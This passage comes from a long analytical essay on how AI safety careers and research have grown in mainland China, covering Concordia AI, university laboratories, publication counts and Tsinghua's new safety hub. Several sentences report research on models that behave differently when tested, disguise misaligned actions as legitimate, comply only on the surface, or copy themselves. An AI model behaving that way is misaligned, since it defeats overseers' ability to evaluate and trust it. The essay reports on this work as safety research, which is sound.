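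Fellows' nationality matters for visas, and where they studied helps establish whether a mainland group could have reached them, but neither shows that one did. To show that, a programme would have to ask its fellows how they first heard of AI safety and publish the answers by country.

The broader figures don't help much. gpcn gave no numbers for the growth in China-related careers since 2018. 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance and that fewer than 10 per cent of them were trying to improve coordination between China and the West, which makes fewer than 100. A few lines later it treated this upper limit as an estimate, giving "only around 100 people" for safety and governance combined, as of 2021, though the true number could have been 30. The figure also covers people of every nationality, most of whom had presumably never taken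 part in a reading group in Beijing or Shanghai.

### How Concordia AI began

Concordia AI is the most visible mainland employer for people who want to work on AI safety outside a university or technology company. I found no page giving its founding year, so the best evidence for the date is what Brian Tse, its founder and chief executive, has said about his own career.

In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview from about autumn 2025, Tse said he had started in AI roughly ten years earlier at Tsinghua University, when the Go-playing program AlphaGo was in the news. He went to Britain because of his interest in AI governance and became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, an early language model. He then returned to Beijing and helped the Beijing Academy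 of AI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia "around that time". An analyst described its work on the EA Forum, apparently in 2022, so it was founded between about 2019 and 2022.

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025). GovAI's *Brian Tse* adds that he studied at Harvard, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong, wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and advised writers of books on AI about publishing in China. None of these accounts mentions a student club or an introductory fellowship. A career in AI safety does not show that Concordia's founder or its staff belonged to the EA or rationalist movement.

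The organisation used to be called Concordia Consulting (安远咨询), and GovAI's page still gives that name. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a forum post from October 2023, also uses it. By May 2024 the organisation was calling itself Concordia AI. It probably changed its name between those dates, unless the post used an old name. The first half of the Chinese name, 安远, stayed the same.

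### What it does and who pays

In slides from May 2024, Concordia AI described itself as a certified social enterprise (a business with a social purpose) and the only one in China focused on AI safety and governance. It said that no government or political group funded it, and that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Fees from mainland companies don't raise the legal problem of a foreign grant, but a student group can't earn them. In the slides, Concordia AI didn't name the clients or say how much of its budget the fees covered, so it is unclear whether they could cover its costs.

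At that point it advised on AI safety and governance in China, helped build the technical field there, and promoted international cooperation. It listed the country's first "AI Safety and Alignment Fellowship" among its achievements, but didn't give dates or the number of fellows. The fellowship is the closest recorded equivalent to the Chinese-language course that jskatt asked about, and its graduates would be the most useful people to trace.

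In the later interview, for a podcast, Tse gave a slightly different list: helping to write standards and policy, working directly with AI companies and laboratories on their safety practices, and convening experts from different countries. He no longer listed field-building separately. He was only outlining the work, and the training may well have continued as part of another category. But if the emphasis did shift, Concordia was moving away from students and towards people who already had influence.

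Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, recently wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Concordia AI launched the second version of a platform that monitors risks from leading models.

No staff count was found. Three people signed the 2024 report, and two others signed newsletter articles in 2026. The organisation therefore includes more people than its founder, but its total size is unclear because those who run events or advise companies have no reason to sign publications.

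### Who could get a job there

A notice on an EA website advertised a job at Concordia, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, with a salary of $76,000 to $108,000 a year and a deadline of 9 November 2025. The researcher would study how advances in AI affect biological risks and would spend at least 70 per cent of the year in Beijing. These details may be unreliable, because the notice carries a warning that AI generated its text, and it lists the job as part-time, which seems inconsistent with the rest of the description.

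If the salary figure is accurate, the job pays well. Lao Mein had put starting pay for a competent machine learning graduate in China at around $30,000 in 2023, and the bottom of Concordia's range is about two and a half times that. Lao Mein had wanted well-paid jobs to build the field, and this was at least one, but one vacancy isn't enough to tell whether the plan would work.

The other post was in Singapore. In an undated notice on a job board, Concordia AI advertised for a *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance* who could read and follow Mandarin at a professional level and write policy analysis in English. Applicants needed a relevant first degree and at least a year or two of experience, or else a graduate degree. The person hired would have to spend at least half the year in Singapore, and Concordia preferred citizens or permanent residents.

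A student who had just finished an eight-week course at a mainland university would not qualify for that post. They would first need a master's degree or a first job elsewhere, and the groups had least to offer people at that stage. The work is also largely explaining China to outsiders, which favours people who have lived both in China and abroad.

Kwan Yee Ng, one of the three who signed the 2024 report, came to Concordia through international relations rather than technical alignment. She has degrees from the London School of Economics and Peking University, according to Carnegie Council. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Kwan Yee Ng*, she worked at Peking University's Institute for International and Strategic Studies before joining Concordia as a senior programme manager, and she also has an affiliation at Oxford.

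Singapore has become a second base. *AI Governance in Singapore*, an event page, lists Concordia offices in both cities. In December 2024, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that works on AI testing, held a closed workshop in Singapore for just over 20 specialists from more than six countries. Mainland graduates can work on the same questions there among Mandarin speakers, but the vacancy favours local residents, which suggests that few such posts will go to newcomers.

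### Companies, think tanks and translation

Most Chinese graduates who want to work on AI will look at companies first. 80,000 Hours lists nine firms that might have relevant positions, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, and reports that most have done at least some work on safety. It also suggests compliance jobs, which DeepSeek has advertised under titles such as "AGI Legal Counsel". In October 2026, Concordia's newsletter had a headline about a new safety department at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

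A safety job at a company may do less good than its title suggests. 80,000 Hours warns that an employee might improve safety or just help the company build more capable systems faster, and recommends joining only where the leadership already cares about the risks. A 23-year-old would find that difficult to judge from a job advertisement. This advice is also the opposite of the demand Lao Mein complained about, that researchers promise never to work on capabilities. The field can hardly insist on that promise if it expects its graduates to earn a living in industry.

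Think tanks and policy institutes are another possibility. Most in China have some link to the government, which usually gives their researchers a more direct way to influence policy than their counterparts in Britain or America have. According to 80,000 Hours, the strongest candidates have studied at a university such as Peking, Tsinghua or Renmin, preferably in computer science or electronic engineering, and have a postgraduate degree in public policy. Chinese citizenship helps most in these jobs. Similar research groups abroad, such as GovAI, may have little room for full-time staff who work on China, so 80,000 Hours suggests offering to volunteer or work on contract.

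Bilingual members of a reading group could also advise publishers. Advisers of this kind helped with the Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark's book about the future of AI. But 80,000 Hours doubts that many people could do this work full-time.

The accounts of the mainland groups identify no participant who took any of these routes or began a doctorate in a Chinese laboratory. The nearest case is the NYU Shanghai participant who had started evaluating recommendation algorithms for bias, but the founder doesn't say whether that was a job, a thesis or a class project.

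The most common outcome is probably that people carried on with their existing plans, which they seldom write forum posts about. Only one of the 12 participants in Shanghai was reported as strongly considering AI safety, even at the end of the course, when enthusiasm should have been highest. Some of the others may have become more generous donors or more thoughtful engineers, which the fellowship would have counted as a success.

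### Reasons to leave and reasons to return

The training draws people abroad. The reading lists were mostly in English, and the named speakers in Concordia's first lecture series all worked abroad, so a student who wanted one of them as a mentor would have to move or work remotely. For technical jobs at Chinese companies, 80,000 Hours recommends first studying at a top graduate school, publishing in leading journals and working at a major AI or technology company, "regardless of location". A student could follow this advice and stay in Beijing, but if the best-known safety teams are in San Francisco and London, many who follow it will go there.

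The shortage of paid work in China also affected where people went, at least until recently. Lao Mein guessed that there were only 10 to 20 such jobs in 2023.

Governments make the journey harder in both directions. Britain vets Chinese postgraduates in AI on security grounds, and American authorities have increased their scrutiny of Chinese researchers' backgrounds in recent years, according to 80,000 Hours. It gives no refusal rates for either country, so it is unclear how many students these checks have stopped and how many they have only discouraged. Tse's route through Britain began before the British rule took effect in September 2020, so someone trying to follow him now might face a check that he did not.

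The Chinese public-sector limits on people who have studied abroad probably affect few alignment students, since most are unlikely to want a police post. Working for an organisation under US trade restrictions may matter more. 80,000 Hours thinks a job at Huawei, SenseTime, Z.ai or the Beijing Academy of AI, which are all under such restrictions, could make it harder to collaborate with American partners on sensitive projects later.

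Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a US security clearance harder to get. Belonging to a reading group in Shanghai would usually involve such contact, so an American student there who hopes to work on AI policy in Washington has a reason not to join, or to keep quiet about it afterwards.

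New jobs in China give people who left a reason to return. Concordia was hiring in Beijing in late 2025, companies were adding safety staff, and as of 2026, 80,000 Hours listed eight Chinese policy institutes working on AI. Chinese citizens who trained abroad have an advantage in applying because of their language and, for work close to the government, their nationality. No published figures show how many people have come back for these jobs.

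China's K visa, launched in October 2025, lets foreign scientists and engineers work in the country for longer and with more flexibility. It is not part of this return, because Chinese citizens do not need it, but it might be useful to a foreigner who once ran a group in Shanghai and later qualified in a technical field.

Family does not come up in any of these accounts. Ageing parents, a partner's job or the cost of a flat probably account for more of these moves than any visa rule does, but people don't usually include such reasons in a conference biography.

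### Who leaves a trace

Only one group has a known number of participants, and none of those 12 people has a published destination. The number of people who took the first semester's course is unknown, as is the number of Concordia's fellows. The anonymous group on Manifund did not report what the people at its events did next. Among organisers, only the NYU Shanghai founder has a published destination.

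The people who can be traced are not typical. Tse and Ng speak at conferences, which publish their biographies in English. The founder in New York could describe the group without worrying about a committee in Shanghai. An engineer at Tencent who once attended the same sort of course has no public biography and no need for one, and an organiser who chose anonymity has good reason to avoid having one.

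Searching for English-language biographies can greatly overstate the share of people who left China. Consider a hypothetical group of 40 people, of whom 10 go abroad and 30 stay in China. If six of those abroad and three of those in China have an English-language biography, the search will find nine people. Two-thirds of them will have left the country, compared with a quarter of the whole group.

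Searching in Chinese would correct part of this, since laboratories and companies list some of their staff. It would not show whether those people had ever belonged to a group, and trying to find out could expose someone who had chosen not to say. It would be safer for organisers to send participants three private questions a year after a course ends, asking where they live, what they do and whether the course made any difference, and to publish only the totals. With 12 people, even totals can identify someone, because "one began a doctorate in alignment at Tsinghua" might be enough for others in the department to recognise the person. Using broad categories and pooling results over several years would avoid that.

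## University laboratories and the training of new AI safety researchers

Students in mainland China can now become AI safety researchers without meeting anyone from an effective altruism or rationalist group. They find a supervisor, join a laboratory, help write papers and earn a degree. Laboratories have rooms, budgets and permission to operate, which the volunteer groups mostly lacked.

### From summer camp to doctorate

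New AI safety researchers usually start with an ordinary degree in computer science or a related subject. In Chinese science departments, a graduate student normally belongs to one supervisor's group, so the choice of supervisor largely determines the research topic. Many departments run summer camps where they assess undergraduates who hope to stay on for a graduate degree.

Tsinghua University's College of AI opened in April 2024 under Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and held an undergraduate summer camp that year. It has since publicised a paper from a leading 2025 machine learning conference on moving large models from "shallow alignment" to "deliberate consideration". A third-year student could attend such a camp because the college is prestigious, join a group that happens to study model safety, and enter the field without having planned to.

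Like students in the technical classes, those who join university laboratories already have technical skills and become concerned about catastrophe later, if at all, whereas the EA route starts with that concern.

### Peking University's alignment group

Yang Yaodong's team at Peking University produced the RICE principles, the BeaverTails dataset and the Safe RLHF training method. Work like this is easy to divide among people with different amounts of experience. In such groups, newcomers generally check labels in a dataset or rerun experiments, doctoral students design the training method, and the supervisor chooses the problem and secures the funding. Searches found no account of how Yang's team divides its work or how many members it has.

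According to Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu*, Qiu, a former member of the Peking University team, went on to work with CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, and then took up an AI safety fellowship with Anthropic in London. He also mentors part-time on two training programmes for newcomers. Research he led won a best paper award at a major language-processing conference in 2025 and another at a 2024 workshop, though it isn't clear how much of that research began in Beijing. Qiu is hardly a typical member, since a foreign institute chose to profile him, but his career shows that researchers can go from a Chinese laboratory to the same fellowships that EA groups abroad recommend to their members.

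Peking University's *Centers for AI+Humanities and Social Sciences* lists Yang, the team's leader, as executive director of its Center for AI Safety and Governance, which combines computer science with law and ethics. The centre may give students who don't write code a way into AI safety, though its public description is about research, not admissions.

The city of Beijing has also backed laboratories. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* describes one led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. "Superalignment" usually means keeping AI systems under human direction after they become more capable than people.

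### From two papers a month to more than fifty

The best measure of growth is Concordia AI's public database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier (most advanced) AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution, which drew on that database, output rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), in *State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months and found that 11 research groups had written a substantial portion of them.

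Monthly output rose about sevenfold in roughly a year, then less than fourfold over the next two years. The growth rate has slowed, but the increase was larger in the later period, at about 40 papers a month compared with 13 in the earlier one.

The figures depend on what counts as a safety paper. Zhou and colleagues' 2024 examples of frontier work included research on making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models. This category is much narrower than what a Chinese university might file under 安全. Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of the report in July, but searches did not find its criteria for including papers, so the 2024 and 2026 figures may not measure the same thing. If Concordia had broadened its criteria to include every paper on tricking a chatbot, for example, part of the growth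 would come from the change in definition.

Even a consistent count of papers would not show how many people wrote them. At 55 papers a month, Chinese groups publish about 660 a year. Assuming six authors per paper, there would be about 2,000 authors if each appeared on two papers a year, but 660 if each appeared on six. These authorship figures are invented, and many of the authors would be students who spend only part of their time on safety. Still, the lower total is more than 30 times Lao Mein's highest guess of 20 AI safety jobs in 2023.

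The database is not enough to compare China with the United States. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said the English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month, a rough estimate he got by asking AI models. He also warned that the number of papers is a poor measure of research.

In 2022, Concordia's analyst complained that few Chinese safety researchers worked on specifying a system's goals correctly. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reported a wave of Chinese papers on how AI agents go wrong, for example by putting finishing a task ahead of safety or by disguising misaligned actions as legitimate ones. These problems are close to the ones that first drew EA and LessWrong readers to AI safety.

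### The Qingzhi hub at Tsinghua

In July 2026, Tsinghua University's College of AI launched the Qingzhi AI safety hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽), a centre that resembles the meeting places of the Western AI safety movement. Tsinghua held the launch ceremony together with an international academic symposium. The university's news item about the event is dated 21 July, but Labenz, who attended, placed the launch a couple of days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai on 17 July, so it took place on about 15 July.

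The following details about the hub come from Labenz, who found no English-language coverage of it. Only the headline of the university's announcement could be found. The hub's founding board has five members, including a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua to help lead it. Its organisers want researchers to come for a time, work there and exchange ideas. They plan to invite foreign researchers to Beijing and to pay for their own students to visit hubs elsewhere.

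Speakers said they had counted about 16 AI safety hubs around the world and wanted to join the best of them. They named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) as models, and also mentioned the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Several people made the comparison, and it fits the plans they described, although speakers at an international event had some reason to praise organisations their guests would know.

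Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight* indicates what copying the organisation would involve. Visiting fellows continue their jobs from its offices for a while, experienced people can take a year-long salaried residency, and specialists attend workshops lasting a day or two. A university can do all of this. Constellation Institute also helps founders start new organisations, which would be much harder to copy in Beijing because of the restrictions on independent nonprofits. Labenz did not report any such plan.

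The source of the hub's money is unclear. The organisers said it came from neither the government nor the university, and Labenz thought it was philanthropic but did not fully understand the arrangement. He admitted that this complicated his view that Chinese donors fund only conventional causes. If the donors are Chinese, the hub has found the kind of support that CSAGI's founder could not find. Even if they are foreign, a university can legally receive their money much more easily than a student club can.

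The hub could do several things that the volunteer groups attempted, such as introducing people to one another and helping them go abroad. But it seems intended for people who already do research, so it would be of limited use to a first-year student who has just read *Human Compatible* and wants to talk about it. By early October 2026 it was less than three months old, and no information had appeared about who worked there.

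At least one of the foreign hubs already has ties to Chinese universities. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* advertises a three-month research fellowship at the Singapore hub, from 21 September to 4 December 2026, with mentors from Tsinghua, Fudan, Concordia AI and Oxford. It pays 5,000 Singapore dollars a month, plus housing, travel and up to $30,000 of computing per project. A student from any country could learn from a Chinese professor there, the reverse of Concordia's first lecture series.

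### What Labenz could see in two weeks

Labenz's main conclusion from his trip was that universities in China do the work that nonprofits do in the United States. He thought Chinese universities had taken up AI safety faster than American universities, but more slowly than American nonprofits. The professor who called *AI 2027* "too political" also told him that colleagues did not spend lunch swapping estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and asked whether Americans really did.

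This testimony is useful but limited. It comes from one visitor who spent two weeks in the country and named nobody he met, so no one can check whether the professor was typical. He relied on interpreters and found some panel discussions almost impossible to follow. Organisers kept him out of some closed meetings because he was known mainly as a podcaster. He says he tends to look for the positive, though he paid for the trip himself and accepted only about six meals.

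He was also likely to meet the most outward-looking researchers, since they were the ones who invited foreigners to events. He heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western scheme to slow the country down. He met nobody who said they believed this, but people who do probably don't attend the launch of an AI safety hub.

His account of the research is easier to check, because he named published papers. One, from December 2024, claims that advanced AI systems can already copy themselves. Another, from May 2025, is about whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. A third, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a Western proposal for AI systems whose safety people can verify, in its opening paragraph. These examples are good evidence that some Chinese laboratories study loss of control, but he picked them for their similarity to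 Western work, so they don't show how common such papers are.

### What a laboratory offers that a reading group can't

A doctorate gives students much more time to learn than an introductory course does. The weekly part of AI Safety Fundamentals takes about 32 hours, while a student who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year spends 7,680 hours on a four-year doctorate. The course was meant only to introduce people to the subject, but in China there was often nothing to follow it. A laboratory can also pay students, provide computers and put their names on papers that employers will recognise.

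A university laboratory can also cope with the turnover that ended the NYU Shanghai group. The professor stays and the department admits new students every year, so the laboratory doesn't depend on persuading a busy student to take over.

In exchange, the student has less choice of research questions. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed that capability and safety should advance together, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Labenz found this idea widely accepted in China, and thought it implied little point in developing safety measures for capabilities that don't exist yet. Much of the Western field began with that sort of work, when most professors would have considered it a waste of a student's career.

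The loss may be smaller than it sounds. Chinese researchers study deception and self-replication in AI, which seemed far-fetched not long ago. They may have begun after others had found ways to test these ideas experimentally, which is a sensible time for a doctoral student to start. A country can save a lot of effort by letting others explore strange ideas first and then working on the ones that hold up. The risk is that some important questions seem strange or interesting only in China, and foreign nonprofits will not explore those.

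On the trip, Labenz repeatedly asked whether anyone was trying to base an AI system's character on Confucian thought, and found nobody who was. A professor answered that his generation was probably the weakest in Chinese history on traditional philosophy, because they were all engineers. The bilingual student in Shanghai who wanted to start a national EA group had similar trouble finding Chinese texts to build on. A reading group with one good philosophy student might have made more progress on this question than a laboratory of programmers.

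### How independent the laboratories are

University centres tend to describe safety research as a service to national goals. Peking University's centre aims to safeguard "the healthy growth of China's AI sector", and Beihang University's Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, which has a division for trustworthy AI, promises to support national strategies and regional economic development. These statements are weak evidence of what the laboratories do, because professors everywhere describe their work in terms their funders prefer, and almost any safety project could fit a goal as broad as healthy growth.

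China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's aims for AI, which centre on its political goals, constrain individual scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. On this view, the main problem is that the state has a large say in what counts as harm, so a student could spend years making a chatbot refuse requests more reliably without being free to question which requests it refuses.

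Constellation's list of dangers includes loss of control of AI, events that kill huge numbers of people, and authoritarian regimes using AI to entrench themselves on a large scale. A hub at Tsinghua could easily adopt the first two as concerns, since Xi Jinping has called for safeguards against loss of control, but it seems unlikely to adopt the third. Research on whether China should slow down its own AI companies would probably be awkward too.

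American nonprofits are freer to choose such topics, but they have to please their donors, and the collapse of FTX showed how quickly a donor's money can disappear. The volunteer groups in China were independent of the state's priorities, and the anonymous group was also independent of most foreign money, but they could barely meet and so had little opportunity to use that independence. A laboratory is now clearly the better choice for someone who wants to do technical research on keeping AI under control, though someone who wants to ask what AI should be for, or who should control it, may still be better off discussing it with a few trusted friends.

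### Did the earlier groups help to start this?

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may explain the growth of the university work better than the volunteer groups do, although the groups came first. Todd was discussing a Chinese movement in 2018, and the NYU Shanghai fellowship began in September 2022, before the number of papers started to climb in 2023. But the fellowship reached perhaps a couple of dozen students on one campus, while ChatGPT affected every AI laboratory in the world.

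In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) draw on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources to trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. International events then made the subject respectable, especially the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They also point out that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership, which gives professors worried about AI far more influence than students who share their concerns. Tsinghua is at the centre of this network, and the national association that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes lists a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

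Senior scientists had their own contacts abroad. According to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with Stuart Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group has met five times, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang signed its latest declaration, on attacks that use AI. Yao is also dean of the college where the new hub opened. This link doesn't prove that the dialogues led to the hub, but nothing comparable connects the hub to a student group.

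Two weaker links to the earlier community are the unspecified help with the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible* that gpcn mentioned, and Concordia AI's early teaching. Some of Concordia's students may well have gone on to write papers in the database, but nobody has published their names or where they went next. Concordia is also a professional organisation, so even a strong link to it would not show that campus clubs or LessWrong meetups had contributed.

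Ideas from the wider movement have reached the laboratories. At the hub's launch, Chinese researchers' slides included the logos of METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, Western organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, as inspiration. Labenz saw a "total LessWrong cultural victory" in a 2026 Chinese paper about models that comply on the surface while their internal representations remain unaligned. But a doctoral student can learn these ideas from English-language papers without a reading group in China. Labenz thought that much of the similarity would have arisen anyway, because both countries are building the same technology and running into the same problems.

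The numbers also make it unlikely that the groups supplied many of the field's researchers. On the earlier, generous assumptions, a campus group that lasted five years would produce ten candidates, of whom two or three might end up in the field. Ten such groups would contribute about 25 people, while the field now has at least several hundred authors. One or two people could have made a real difference in early 2023, when Chinese researchers were publishing only a couple of these papers a month, but no account identifies anyone who moved from a mainland EA or rationalist group into one of these laboratories.
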